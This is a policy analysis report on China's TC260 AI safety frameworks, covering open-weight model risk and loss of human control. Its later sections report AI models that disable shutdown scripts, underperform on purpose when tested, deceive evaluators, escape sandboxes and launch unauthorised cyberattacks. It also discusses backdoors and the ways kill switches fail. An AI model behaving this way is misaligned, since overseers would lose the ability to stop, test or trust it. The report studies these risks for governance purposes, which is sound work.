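# How TC260 and the China AI Safety and Development Association treat open-source and loss-of-control risk

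## The two bodies, their documents and their legal weight

The AI Safety Governance Framework is an official Chinese catalogue of AI risks and recommended responses. National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260), which drafts many of China's technical standards for AI, has published three versions, all of them guidance rather than law: 1.0 on 9 September 2024, 2.0 on 15 September 2025 and 3.0 on 14 September 2026. Each came out during China's annual Cybersecurity Week.

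TC260 sits under the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2025) describes the CAC as the country's most powerful regulator of the internet, data and AI. CNCERT-CC, the national computer emergency response centre, is also under the CAC and convened the AI institutions, research institutes and companies that wrote version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework, according to the CAC's notice, which appears in English in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. The acknowledgments list Alibaba, Huawei, universities, leading laboratories and technical organisations close to the government. TC260 itself convened the drafters of version 3.0. Xinhua's announcement, *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), names the Chinese Academy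 of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's own data and technology centre among them, and does not mention CNCERT-CC.

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is a network of Chinese research institutions that launched at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), it was framed as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes, the national bodies that study and test advanced models in countries such as the UK. In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (2025), Singer, Elmgren and Guest called its emergence a pivotal moment for China's governance of the most advanced AI.

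### Safety, security and two other terms

The "safety" in the title of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) translates *anquan* (安全), which covers both "safety" and "security". The official English text uses both words, with "safety" in the title, "safety and security risks" in a heading, and "equal emphasis on development and security" in a principle. Other translators use "security" in the title, so the document also circulates in English as the *AI Security Governance Framework*.

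The breadth of the word *anquan* matters more than its translation. TC260 counted false answers from chatbots, threats to "ideological security", foreign export controls that cut off the supply of chips, and AI that tries to seize control from humans as *anquan* risks. A Chinese official who calls AI *anquan* a priority may have any of these in mind.

An open-weight model is one that anyone can download, run and modify because its trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves, are public. The frameworks call such models "open-source". The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) notes that Chinese developers have promoted these models partly by arguing that cybersecurity teams can inspect and adapt them for defensive work.

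In this report, "loss of control" mainly means AI systems acting beyond human direction and correction. The frameworks use the phrase more loosely. Version 1.0 also applies it to AI systems in cars or power grids that fail because of improper use or an attack, and a passage in version 2.0 applies it to the spread of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. A count of the phrase would therefore overstate how much TC260 has written about AI systems escaping human control.

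### From a risk to a countermeasure

Each framework opens with principles and a list of risks, followed by a chapter on technical countermeasures, a chapter on governance measures, and a set of practical guidelines. For example, in 1.0 TC260 listed the risk that AI could greatly lower the expertise a person needs to design or acquire nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. The technical countermeasures are to keep sensitive data from those fields out of the training data and to get better at tracing what customers finally use an AI system for. The governance chapter covers what research bodies, companies, government agencies and industry associations should do. In 2.0 it includes a call for a national system of AI safety assessment.

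The risks and countermeasures in 1.0 are only loosely paired. For models and algorithms, it lists six risks, including opaque reasoning, bias and inputs that attackers craft to mislead a model. It lists only two countermeasures for these risks, which are to make AI more explainable and to adopt secure development standards. Most countermeasures in 1.0 are a sentence or two long and give a direction, but no threshold that an engineer could test a model against. Standards are meant to supply those thresholds.

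In 1.0, TC260 sorted risks into two categories. *Inherent* risks come from the technology's models, data and computing systems. *Application* risks come from its use, and 1.0 divides them into cyberspace, physical, cognitive and ethical risks. In 2.0, TC260 added *derivative* risks, the wider effects of AI on society and the environment. *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, by SESEC, a European-funded project that monitors Chinese standards, gives job replacement, pressure on energy and resources, and threats to education as examples. TC260 also moved the possibility of AI escaping human control into this new category from the ethical risks, where 1.0 had listed it last.

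TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) explains the reasoning behind the three categories most clearly. As a product of information technology, AI has flaws like any other software. As a tool, it is open to mistaken, careless or malicious use. As a science that imitates and extends human intelligence, it can disturb social structures and ethical rules, and might even slip out of human control. The English half of 3.0 calls the third category "secondary" in one heading and "derivative" in another, but the Chinese word is the same. Xi Jinping has used that word too, in the phrase "inherent and secondary risks", which DigiChina's *Forum* highlights from his speech at the World AI Conference, the yearly event in Shanghai where China presents its AI policy to foreign visitors. This is some evidence that the committee and the top leadership share a vocabulary, though it does not show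 who took it from whom.

### Five levels of risk

Version 1.0 sorts risks by kind, not severity. DLA Piper's *China releases AI safety governance framework* (2024) contrasts this with the European Union's AI Act, which sorts AI systems into four levels, from minimal to unacceptable risk, and attaches legal requirements to each.

TC260 introduced a grading scheme of its own in 2.0. Three factors go into a grade:

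- the level of intelligence of the system
- the application, meaning what people use it for and in what setting
- the scale on which they use it

There are five grades, which SESEC translates as low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious risk. Two of the three grading factors, application and scale, describe the deployment rather than the model. A language model is equally intelligent whether it drafts emails in one office or directs ambulances for a city, but the two deployments could well receive different grades. This is a particular problem for open-weight models, because a developer who publishes the parameters cannot know every use others will make of them.

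Sheehan and Singer found the scheme "relatively high-level and a bit bureaucratic". It is a template that the drafters want sector regulators to adapt to their own fields, and a high grade does not by itself create any obligation. TC260 kept the three factors in 3.0. CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a state media report on that version, stressed matching measures to the level of risk and making the framework workable in practice.

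### How guidance turns into standards

The CAC's notice classifies 2.0 as a TC260 "technical document". SESEC's *TC260 Calls for Comments on the Draft AI Security Standards System* (2025) explains that the committee produces national standards, either mandatory or recommended, as well as implementation guidelines and technical documents, and that it may later turn a technical document into a national standard. The framework is unlikely to become a standard as a whole, since it ranges from chip supply to emotional dependence on chatbots. In practice the committee takes up single topics from it.

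Sheehan and Singer compare the framework with the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which is also voluntary, and expect China to turn its guidance into binding rules much faster than the United States. By December 2024, three months after version 1.0, TC260 had a plan with 43 current and future standards projects, according to SESEC's *Landscape of Artificial Intelligence Security Standards in China* (2024). In January 2025 the committee opened a draft of this "standards system" to public comment, with an annex that matched the standards to the risks in version 1.0. By then it had published 12 recommended national standards on AI and was working on six more, along with one mandatory standard.

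The mandatory standard, on labelling AI-generated content, took effect on 1 September 2025, according to *TC260 National AI Standards*, a guide by the compliance vendor Tech Jacks Solutions. Sheehan and Singer cite the labelling standards as proof that the route from framework to standard works. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because SESEC ties the labelling standard to Article 12 of China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, a binding regulation in force since August 2023. The CAC had therefore required labels under that regulation for a year before framework 1.0 existed, though the framework may have helped to order and speed up work on the standard.

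The Standardization Administration of China's recommended standard *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) sets basic safety requirements for generative AI services and took effect on 1 November 2025. It too corresponds to an existing regulation, the Interim Measures. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated the standard, thought it unclear how far anyone could enforce its stricter parts while Chinese companies compete so hard and replace their models so quickly. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21* observed that the first final national standards on AI security still dealt with current harms, not the emerging risks of the most advanced models. TC260's demonstrated progress along this route has therefore been mostly in areas where the CAC already had a regulation to enforce.

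Risk grading is a better test because the scheme was new in 2.0. Ten days after the release, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal standard for classifying and grading AI risks. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that the topic was on the committee's list of priorities again in April 2026, along with the safety of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own). The drafting was still going on half a year after the invitation.

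TC260 has given AI safety more staff and standing. Until 2026 its AI work belonged to a special group that also handled quantum computing and other new technologies. On 20 March 2026 the committee announced a dedicated AI Safety Working Group, known as WG9, under Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Lab. One vice-chair comes from CNCERT-CC and another from a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. At the first meeting Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" and for countries to explore recognising each other's test results. The group's mandate includes proposing a new standards system, because only the draft for 1.0 existed at that point. WG9's second plenary in May brought together more than 350 people from over 200 organisations to discuss 16 proposed national standards, according to Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026).

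Officials concede that testing lags. When 3.0 came out, CNR reported, Wang Zhiwei of the CAC's data and technology centre told state media that China urgently needed regular professional testing to detect contaminated training data and backdoors in open-source components, and to measure the strength of models' guardrails.

### Diplomacy or domestic policy?

Readers of the frameworks disagree about whether TC260 wrote them for a foreign or a domestic audience. If the audience is foreign, the passages on catastrophic risk might be there mainly to make China look responsible, whereas passages meant for a domestic audience are more likely to reflect what Chinese officials think and to foreshadow rules.

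Much evidence supports the diplomatic reading. All three versions come with an English text. According to its opening paragraph, 1.0 is meant to implement the Global AI Governance Initiative, China's 2023 statement of principles for the world, and to build consensus among governments and international organisations. *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (Lin, 2025) introduced 2.0 to English readers of *Science and Technology Daily* in similar terms. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, told China Daily that 2.0 brought China closer to international norms and offered the world a Chinese solution. Geopolitechs also sees a shift from a domestic focus in 1.0 to an international one in 2.0, citing the latter's calls for rule-making through the UN, the G20 and BRICS.

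Sheehan and Singer instead see the framework as a roadmap for the Chinese bureaucracy that also lets China lead by example. They do not think it lays the groundwork for any particular international agreement. They note that the CAC released 2.0 at Cybersecurity Week, an event for a Chinese public, when it could have waited a week for the UN General Assembly, where China presented a loosely worded initiative on spreading AI through the economy. They also give weight to the record of domestic standards.

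Later events mostly support those who think the framework is meant to do more than impress foreigners. SESEC (2025) reported that 2.0 would be the main guideline for TC260's own work on AI safety standards, and committee members spent part of a standards week in Kunming explaining how. TC260 launched 3.0 at Cybersecurity Week again, this time in Jinan, according to China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026). The new text does include a passage on working through the World AI Cooperation Organization, an international body that China proposed, but the 16 draft standards and the room of 350 people suggest that TC260 was not writing only for foreigners.

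The domestic reading does not show that 2.0 is a working plan for every one of the nearly thirty risks it lists. Sheehan and Singer say that control of politically sensitive content has driven China's binding AI rules so far. The framework could be a working plan for labels and training data but little more than a statement of concern about runaway AI. One speaker in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, a conversation from May 2026, read 2.0 in roughly this way, as a sign that the Chinese government had raised AI safety as something to think through but had not yet made up its mind.

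## Risks from open-source models in the three frameworks

TC260's treatment of open-source models changed a good deal between 2024 and 2026. Version 1.0 of its framework described openness as a way to protect China's supply of AI technology. Version 2.0 named open models as a source of risk, and version 3.0 acknowledged that a developer cannot repair every copy of an open model after release.

### Openness as a remedy in 1.0

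The English text of 1.0 uses the word "open-source" once, in section 5.5, on the supply chain. There TC260 proposed to "make AI technologies available to the public under open-source terms" and to develop chips, frameworks and software jointly. The proposal responds to the risk in entry 3.1.3(c), that "certain countries" use export restrictions to cut off chips, software and tools. Open-source release helps with this risk because a foreign supplier that stops selling chips or closes accounts still cannot take back software that is already public.

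Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, argue that Chinese government bodies, banks and the military can run a model offline on classified data only if they hold its weights (parameters). Nobody else can then switch the model off, so the fact that a release cannot be revoked was an advantage before it became a concern.

The entry in 1.0 that comes closest to a risk from open models is 3.2.1(e), "security flaw transmission caused by model reuse". Developers of AI applications commonly take a foundation model, a large general-purpose one, and fine-tune it, which means training it further for their own task. Security flaws in the foundation model can carry over to the models built on it. The entry does not mention openness, and it also applies to a closed model whose owner lets customers fine-tune it.

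The table at the end of 1.0 lists two countermeasures for this entry. Measure 4.2.1(a) is a mechanism to protect a model from interference and tampering "during operation", and 4.2.1(b) is a safeguard for outputs that contain sensitive personal information or important data. Neither would catch an inherited flaw. For example, someone could plant a backdoor in a foundation model so that a certain phrase makes it ignore its instructions. If a bank then fine-tuned that model, even perfect protection against tampering would leave the backdoor in place.

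Two other provisions in 1.0 fit the problem better, though the table does not link them to model reuse. Under Measure 4.1.3(d), developers should track flaws in the software and hardware they build on and repair them promptly. Under Guideline 6.2(e), service providers should review developers' responsibility statements so that they can trace responsibility back through every model in the chain. That works only if each developer has issued a statement and stands behind it, which an anonymous user who uploads a modified model is unlikely to do.

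### Malicious models in 2.0

Chinese developers released open models quickly over the following year, and Sheehan and Singer think this is why TC260 gave such models much more attention in version 2.0. They call version 2.0 the first authoritative discussion of the risks of open weights, from a government that had generally supported open-source models.

One new risk is a stronger form of the old entry on reuse. Defects in an open base model can spread and grow as other people fine-tune and deploy it. Alibaba's Qwen models alone have more than 100,000 derivatives on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, according to Cheung and Wang. Not every derivative will inherit every flaw, but no developer could contact the makers of so many models.

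The other risk is deliberate misuse. TC260 warned that open foundation models make it "easier for criminals to train 'malicious models.'" The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state think tank, gave a related example in a report discussed in ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*. In September 2025, black-market tools such as KawaiiGPT spread on the code-sharing site GitHub, and a user could set them up on a Linux computer in under five minutes. In response, ChinAI quotes an analysis that describes these tools as a help to "low-level hackers", a more modest danger than the ease of installation might suggest.

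To address these risks, TC260 proposed stronger assessment of how security flaws propagate. Sheehan and Singer found this "unsatisfying", which seems fair. A bank could learn from such an assessment that its model comes from a base model with a known backdoor. But the assessment does very little about malicious models, because criminals remove a model's safeguards deliberately rather than inheriting a flaw by accident.

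### Safeguards and prohibited uses in 3.0

TC260 compared open and closed models in entry 2.1.1(b) of Framework 3.0, which covers unreliable safety mechanisms. The maker of a closed model designs its safety rules alone, so outsiders struggle to audit them and users cannot adjust them to their needs. With an open model, other people may remove, weaken or bypass the safety mechanisms, and no update can repair all copies at once. The committee did not say which kind of model is safer.

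Other entries in 3.0 apply to open models without singling them out. Attackers may alter a model's weights directly or plant backdoors in them. Sensitive information from the training data can stay in the parameters and leak later, which is presumably harder to prevent when anyone can download and probe the parameters. TC260 also kept the entry on foreign export controls, the original motive for openness, and added services to the list of things that other countries might cut off.

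The new version, 3.0, also names prohibited acts in downloading and using open models. In a CCTV interview republished by 华侨网, a Chinese-language news site in Canada, as *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the presenter called these acts red lines and said that 3.0 strengthens the security of the open-source ecosystem and the management of supply chains.

The presenter pointed out that it is odd for a voluntary document to set a red line. Wen Yuheng, an associate professor at China University of Political Science and Law, answered that regulators can use the framework as a standard when they supervise companies. Wen also expected companies that follow it to earn more trust from customers. These incentives could influence a company that has a licence and a reputation to lose, but they don't affect anonymous users, who are the most likely to train a malicious model.

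### A worked example

Suppose a Chinese lab trains a model that is very good at finding weaknesses in software, trains it to refuse requests for attack code, and publishes the weights. A software company in Chengdu fine-tunes a copy into an assistant for a hospital's patients. A criminal group outside China also downloads a copy.

The model falls under at least two risk entries in version 3.0. Its removable safeguards are an *inherent* risk, and its usefulness to attackers is an *application* risk. In the entry for the application risk, TC260 wrote that AI lets people carry out complex network attacks by giving orders in ordinary language.

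On the day of release, the lab can measure only one of the three grading factors, the model's intelligence. Grading by the worst plausible use would put almost every strong open model near the top of the scale, while grading by the expected use would fail to account for the criminal group. The Chengdu company can grade its assistant more easily because it knows who will use it and for what.

Most of the useful countermeasures come before release. The lab can keep dangerous material out of the training data, test how much extra training it takes to remove the model's refusals, and look for flaws that other developers would inherit. In a CCTV report republished by CNR, Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, which helped to draft 3.0, described an evaluation system that combines companies' own assessments, third-party verification and spot checks by regulators. All of these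 measures can work while the lab holds the only copy. The framework also expects companies to build safety into every stage of a product's life, including its withdrawal, but a lab cannot fully withdraw a model it has published.

Regulators can still demand changes after the download, because the Chengdu company offers a service to the public in China and is therefore bound by the Interim Measures for generative AI. If the assistant harms a patient, the company may also be liable. Yablonskaya (2026), in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*, explains that China's Supreme People's Court ties the liability of generative AI providers to fault, so harm alone is not enough. A court would have to decide whether the company had been careless, for example by ignoring a known flaw in the base model. The framework is not law, but it might then matter as a description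 of what a careful company does.

If the lab discovers a flaw, it can publish a corrected version, but it has no technical means of making the Chengdu company install it. A regulator could require the company to do so, but nobody can require it of the criminal group, which has no reason to replace a model that already does what it wants. Under guideline 6.2(i) of 1.0, service providers should reserve the right to end their service when a customer misuses it, but a group that runs the model on its own computers receives no service that a provider could end.

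The lab's licence might help a little. Webster (2026) notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Moonshot AI and Alibaba now seek a share of revenue from outside companies that host their open models. Such terms can bind an identifiable hosting company with assets, so a lab could presumably add safety conditions to them. The lab's last effective control over everyone else's use is the decision whether to publish the weights.

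### Releases and export rules in 2026

Chinese labs and officials faced that decision several times in 2026. On 16 July, Moonshot AI, a Beijing startup, released Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. Tsinghua CISS, a research centre on international security, describes it as the world's largest open-weight model to date. Within a day, it had replaced Anthropic's Fable 5 at the top of a widely watched leaderboard for frontend coding, which is programming the part of software that users see. According to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), it was the first Chinese model to do so.

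At the World AI Conference the next day, Xi Jinping called on countries to "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing", in Webster's translation, though he also asked for security and control. Moonshot uploaded the full weights on 27 July, a day ahead of schedule. Officials had eleven days between the announcement and the upload to stop the release if they had wanted to.

How dangerous this release was is disputed. Free Systems' *Self-Regulation Meets the Open-Weight Problem*, written before the weights were released, judged K3 nearly as powerful as Fable on a range of coding tasks and said it had none of Fable's guardrails. A later analysis by the US and UK governments, which Webster cites, found that top Chinese models were significantly behind the best American ones in offensive cyber abilities. It also found that K3's safeguards did not stop the model from attempting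 to develop exploits. The government analysis is better evidence on cyberattacks, because a high score in frontend coding is a poor measure of a model's ability to carry them out. Both assessments suggest that K3's safeguards were weak.

Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, was more cautious with its next model. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported on 10 September that the company was releasing GLM-5.3 in stages. A staged release delays the irreversible step, which gives the developer time to watch how people use the model and fix problems. In October, Concordia AI also reported that Kimi was curbing cyber offence. These precautions are welcome, but TC260's guidance may not have caused them, since labs have their own reasons to avoid a scandal.

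The Ministry of Commerce has gone further than TC260. According to a Reuters report cited by The Wire China, by early July the ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on foreign access to their most advanced models, including a possible ban on public release. Cheung and Wang add that officials at the meetings raised the idea of treating leaks or theft of AI technology as an offence under the National Security Law.

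On 16 October China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, October 2026) reported that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but not foreign access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and would simplify licensing for open-source exports. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would stay freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (ChinaTalk, October 2026) reported that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect.

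The effect on open weights depends largely on how these two provisions fit together. The weights of K3 are already public, so the exemption should cover them. If a successor contained a listed technology, Moonshot would apparently need a licence, though a simplified one, before it first published the weights. The government would then have a check on the release before the weights became public, which is the only time a check can work. There is a small precedent in 1.0, from 2024. Under measure 4.1.2(f), companies providing models abroad should comply with export controls, though this was only one of two sentences in an item on a list about training data.

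Analysts read the draft differently. Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security saw a potential shift in Beijing's "longtime embrace of open-weight models". Concordia AI said the controls were "not the end of open weight". The exemption and the simplified licence support Concordia AI's reading for now, although officials can still refuse a simplified licence.

### Will Beijing restrict open weights?

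Cheung and Wang think Beijing is converging on "tiered governance", in which developers would release basic models freely, submit frontier models to a security review, and keep the most sensitive ones inside China. Their best evidence comes from Chinese legal scholars. At a roundtable of the Supreme People's Court in May 2026, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed that developers only have to file basic open-source technology with the authorities. Frontier technology would face export controls and a security assessment, and core national security technology would in principle stay closed. Huang Li, in research supported by a major state fund, wants a negative list that would bar developers from publishing any model whose weights could help someone work out how to make biological or chemical weapons, or whose parameters could help someone find vulnerabilities in computer systems.

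By late July, a commentary account run by CCTV was explaining the reasoning behind tiers to a general audience. This suggests some official interest, but Cheung and Wang concede that the system was still only being discussed among scholars and in state media. The October draft, which came after their article, moves slightly in the direction they predicted.

The argument that China *should* set limits is that its models are getting better. The Wire China argues that the closer they come to the frontier, the more an open release spreads powerful abilities beyond Beijing's control, including to people who want to use them for cyberattacks or biological design. Setting limits does not have to mean closing every model. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a general report on advanced open-weight models, proposes that developers earn more openness by demonstrating safety, instead of treating openness as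 a goal in itself.

Webster, a Stanford researcher who edits the DigiChina Project, is less sure that a clampdown is coming. He says the Chinese government has embraced open models while insisting equally on security, and has not decided how to balance the two. In his view, the government could stop Chinese companies from publishing weights, and since it allowed K3's release, it evidently did not consider the risk unacceptable. He expects officials to step in only when risks that they cannot reduce by other means outweigh the economic and reputational benefits.

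Open models have considerable benefits. They put Chinese technology into products around the world, bring attention and investment to startups, and undercut expensive American rivals while chip controls make it hard for Chinese companies to serve all their users themselves. Cheung and Wang agree with much of this, and add that Chinese chipmakers can tune their hardware to a model once its weights are public.

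Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would be the trigger, because the state already watches the platforms where dissidents would have to reach people. A serious cyber incident is more plausible. So is a demonstration that a model can help someone create a pathogen, but officials might respond to that by requiring developers to filter training data and strengthen refusals. TC260 acknowledges in 3.0 that users can remove an open model's safeguards, which counts against Webster's argument because it makes stronger refusals a weak substitute for withholding the weights. Filtering training data is a better substitute because it leaves the model without the dangerous knowledge, though a determined user could try to train that knowledge back in.

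Another reason for Beijing to wait is that Chinese labs are behind American ones, which should therefore run into new dangers first. Webster reports a Silicon Valley consensus that the leading open Chinese models trail the best American ones by about six months. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, gave investors an estimate of two years, which Cheung and Wang attribute to China's shortage of computing power. The argument is reasonable as long as the gap lasts and American companies disclose what goes wrong, but models like K3 weaken it by narrowing the gap.

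Companies may also close their models without a government order. Alibaba kept the strongest version of Qwen 3.6 to itself, then returned to publishing weights with Qwen 3.8. Webster attributes this mainly to business strategy. *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all*, a first-hand account in The Strategist, describes a conversation with Moonshot technicians who said the research team favoured open source while the marketing team wanted the higher revenue from closed models. A closed release from a Chinese lab is therefore poor evidence of a change in policy.

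A blanket ban looks unlikely, but a review of the strongest models looks fairly likely. Running the review well would be harder than introducing it. The Wire China points out that regulators lack reliable ways to measure dangerous capabilities, so they will sometimes misjudge which models should pass, and an open model approved by mistake then spreads around the world.

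## Loss of human control in the three frameworks

TC260 discusses AI escaping human control in all three frameworks, and treats the danger as less remote in each new version. The countermeasures have also improved, but most are ways of stopping a system. They require an operator who is able and willing to use them, which is a weak assumption when anyone can download the model.

### Three meanings of the phrase

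TC260 sometimes uses "loss of control" to mean ordinary malfunction, as in entry 3.2.2(a) of version 1.0. In this sense, a self-driving car that swerves because someone has tampered with its sensors is out of control in the same way as a car with failed brakes. TC260 still uses this meaning in version 3.0, where it says that one robot or vehicle going out of control could set off a chain of accidents in an automated warehouse or a fleet of connected cars.

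In 2.0, the phrase also covers "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, as Sheehan and Singer quote it. Developers train models on very broad data, which may include the basics of such weapons, and some systems also search outside documents before they answer. A terrorist could exploit both. Governments would then lose control of the knowledge because it gets past their existing restrictions, even though the model does exactly what its user asks.

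The remaining meaning of loss of control is AI that acts beyond human direction. Backup systems and quick repairs help with malfunctions, and filtering the training data helps limit weapons knowledge. But a remedy for AI that escapes human direction has to work even when the AI acts against it.

### Emergency controls in 1.0

TC260 gave this risk one sentence in version 1.0 of its framework. In entry 3.2.4(c), it warned that AI might acquire external resources on its own, replicate itself, become self-aware, seek external power and attempt "to seize control from humans". The official English version is blunter than the account in The Straits Times, in which the committee said only that it could not rule out such a development.

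An evaluator can test for some items on this list, such as a model's ability to obtain computing power or copy itself to another server, but there is no agreed test for self-awareness. The scenario doesn't require self-awareness, since an AI might copy itself just because a second copy helps to finish a task.

The table at the end of 1.0 lists only one technical countermeasure for this risk, measure 4.2.4(b), under which AI systems in government departments, critical infrastructure and areas that affect public safety or health should have "high-efficient emergency management and control measures". The table lists the same measure for the risk that AI will change people's views on employment, fertility and education.

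Suppose a software company's coding agent copies itself onto rented servers. The measure in 4.2.4(b) does not apply to the company, because it is not in a key sector. If the measure did apply, the company would have emergency controls over the original agent but not over the copy. People also use emergency controls only after they notice an emergency, and a power-seeking AI would have a reason to avoid notice. Nothing in 4.2.4(b) would help a developer find out before deployment whether a model is able or inclined to copy itself, seek power or avoid detection.

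The table pairs the malfunction risk with 4.2.2(b), which is about tracing the end use of AI systems to prevent the manufacture of weapons of mass destruction. Emergency controls would suit a malfunctioning power grid much better. The drafters seem to have filled in the table by chapter heading, without checking each pair.

Other parts of 1.0 come closer to addressing loss of human control. In section 5.1, TC260 proposed registering AI systems whose "computing and reasoning capacities have reached a certain threshold", but did not set the threshold. With registration, the government would at least know where the most capable systems are. TC260 also asks developers for reliable alignment algorithms, which make a model's behaviour match human values (6.1(d)), and recommends testing models in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment (6.1(h)). Users in key sectors should keep AI under human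 authorisation and be able to switch quickly to human or traditional methods after an accident (6.3(h) and (i)). A hospital could already follow that last guideline to protect its patients, but this would do nothing about a copy of the AI running elsewhere.

### Leaps in intelligence and one-click control in 2.0

In version 2.0 of its framework, TC260 added a governance principle on trustworthy application and preventing loss of control. It also changed the loss-of-control scenario. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025) quotes a warning of "sudden, beyond-expectation 'leaps' in intelligence", after which AI might acquire resources, replicate itself and compete with humans for control.

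A sudden leap in capability makes loss of control harder to prevent, because the new model may be too capable for safeguards that developers designed for its predecessor. The leap would also make the model's risk grade out of date, since the grade depends partly on the system's level of intelligence. If models improve gradually, regulators can test each one and tighten the safeguards before the next.

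A new appendix sets out fundamental principles for trustworthy AI, with human control at the top. According to Sheehan and Singer, the appendix calls for a control system at critical stages so that "humans retain the final decision-making authority". Jiang writes that the principles also require value alignment.

TC260 proposed "circuit breakers and one-click control" for "extreme situations". A circuit breaker normally cuts a system off automatically when it exceeds some limit, while one-click control suggests that a person can halt the system with a single command. Geopolitechs calls them kill switches. They are a clear improvement on 1.0 because an engineer could build one and an inspector could check that it works.

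### Reported behaviour and AI agents in 3.0

In 2.0, TC260 described the leap as something that might happen one day, but in the preface to 3.0 it wrote that AI already shows a "self-accelerating" trend, in which models learn and optimise on their own and improve themselves recursively. In recursive self-improvement, an AI helps to build a better AI, which is then better at building the next one. The committee called for vigilance about whether the speed and direction of this process will exceed what humans can foresee and control.

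The more important change is in the list of *inherent* risks. Under 2.1.1(d), a model trying to complete a task may obtain system permissions and external resources without authorisation, bypass security protections, deceive its evaluators, hide its real abilities or refuse instructions. Acquiring external resources was the first step of the far-off scenario in 1.0. Two years later, TC260 grouped it with hallucination as a flaw of models and did not mention self-awareness.

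A box beside the entry gives examples from industry reports:

- Some models kept working after a user told them to shut down, by changing or disabling the shutdown script.
- Some recognised that they were in a test and deliberately performed worse, or concealed what they had done.
- Some broke out of an isolated environment to improve their test scores and intruded into real outside systems.

TC260 did not name the models or say how often they behaved this way, so the box shows that such behaviour is possible, but not that it is common. TC260 still reasonably concluded that these cases cast doubt on whether people can interrupt a model and whether safety tests measure what they should. The doubt about tests is a particular problem for the framework because many of its other measures rely on testing.

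Another entry, 2.2.3(c), describes an agent that is pursuing a legitimate task, decides by itself that a cyberattack would help, and carries one out. The entry followed a July 2026 case in which, according to The Straits Times, escaped OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, which used GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, to analyse the intrusion.

Agents get the most attention in the new version. Wen Yuheng, the law professor who discussed 3.0 on state television, explained in China Daily that models have moved from answering questions to carrying out tasks, so an agent's actions in virtual space now affect the real world. TC260 added an appendix with a risk management framework for agents that takes up nine pages of the Chinese text, compared with about one page for the countermeasures for derivative risks, the category that includes AI escaping human control.

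The main text sorts the risks of agents into four groups:

- *Identity and permissions*: someone steals an agent's credentials, or its owner gives it more access than it needs.
- *Reasoning and planning*: the agent misunderstands the user's intention, strays from the planned path or has its goal hijacked.
- *Tools*: an attacker tampers with a tool or plug-in that the agent calls.
- *Memory*: an attacker corrupts or steals what the agent has stored.

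Most of the risks on this list are cybersecurity risks that involve a human attacker. Only the entry on reasoning and planning clearly includes an agent that goes wrong by itself, and TC260 also named outside interference as a cause in that entry. A company could address nearly everything on the list and still have an agent that disables its own shutdown script, a risk that belongs to the separate entry on models.

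### Who can stop the system?

A bank that runs an AI agent on its own servers could use a circuit breaker to cut the agent off when it exceeds a transfer limit, and one-click control to let an employee halt it at any time. The bank would still have to notice the problem early and be willing to stop a system that earns it money. The stop command would also have to work, which the shutdown cases in 3.0 make less certain. The bank can reduce the risk of the command failing by putting the switch somewhere the agent has no permission to change, such as in network equipment.

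Final human decision-making is hard to apply to an agent that may take thousands of small steps in a day. If an employee has to approve every step, the agent saves little work, and if the employee approves only the important steps, someone has to define "important" in advance. The Straits Times reports that guidelines on agents, issued jointly by the CAC and other bodies in May 2026, say users should keep the final say over an agent's autonomous decisions. Geopolitechs notes that much of the document deals with decision boundaries, traceability and human oversight. Clear boundaries would help, but the agent's designers would still have to foresee which steps are dangerous.

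None of these mechanisms gives a developer control over copies of an open-weight model that other people run. A circuit breaker is usually part of the software around a model, not the weights, so whoever runs a copy has to install it separately. A careful company will do so, but a criminal group can leave it out.

The number of operators makes this problem worse. China alone has nearly 1,000 large language models, according to a Bloomberg Intelligence figure in Thorbecke's *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026), and an open model can have any number of operators. To stop a copy abroad, Chinese regulators would have to rely on a foreign government or on a cloud company that knows what its customer is running.

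In August 2026, when Kimi K3's weights were already public, the model bypassed a testing sandbox at Britain's AI Security Institute, according to The Straits Times. Escaping a test environment is much easier than surviving on the open internet while people try to shut the model down. But if a later open model could survive there, one-click control would be useless to its developer.

### How seriously do officials take the risk?

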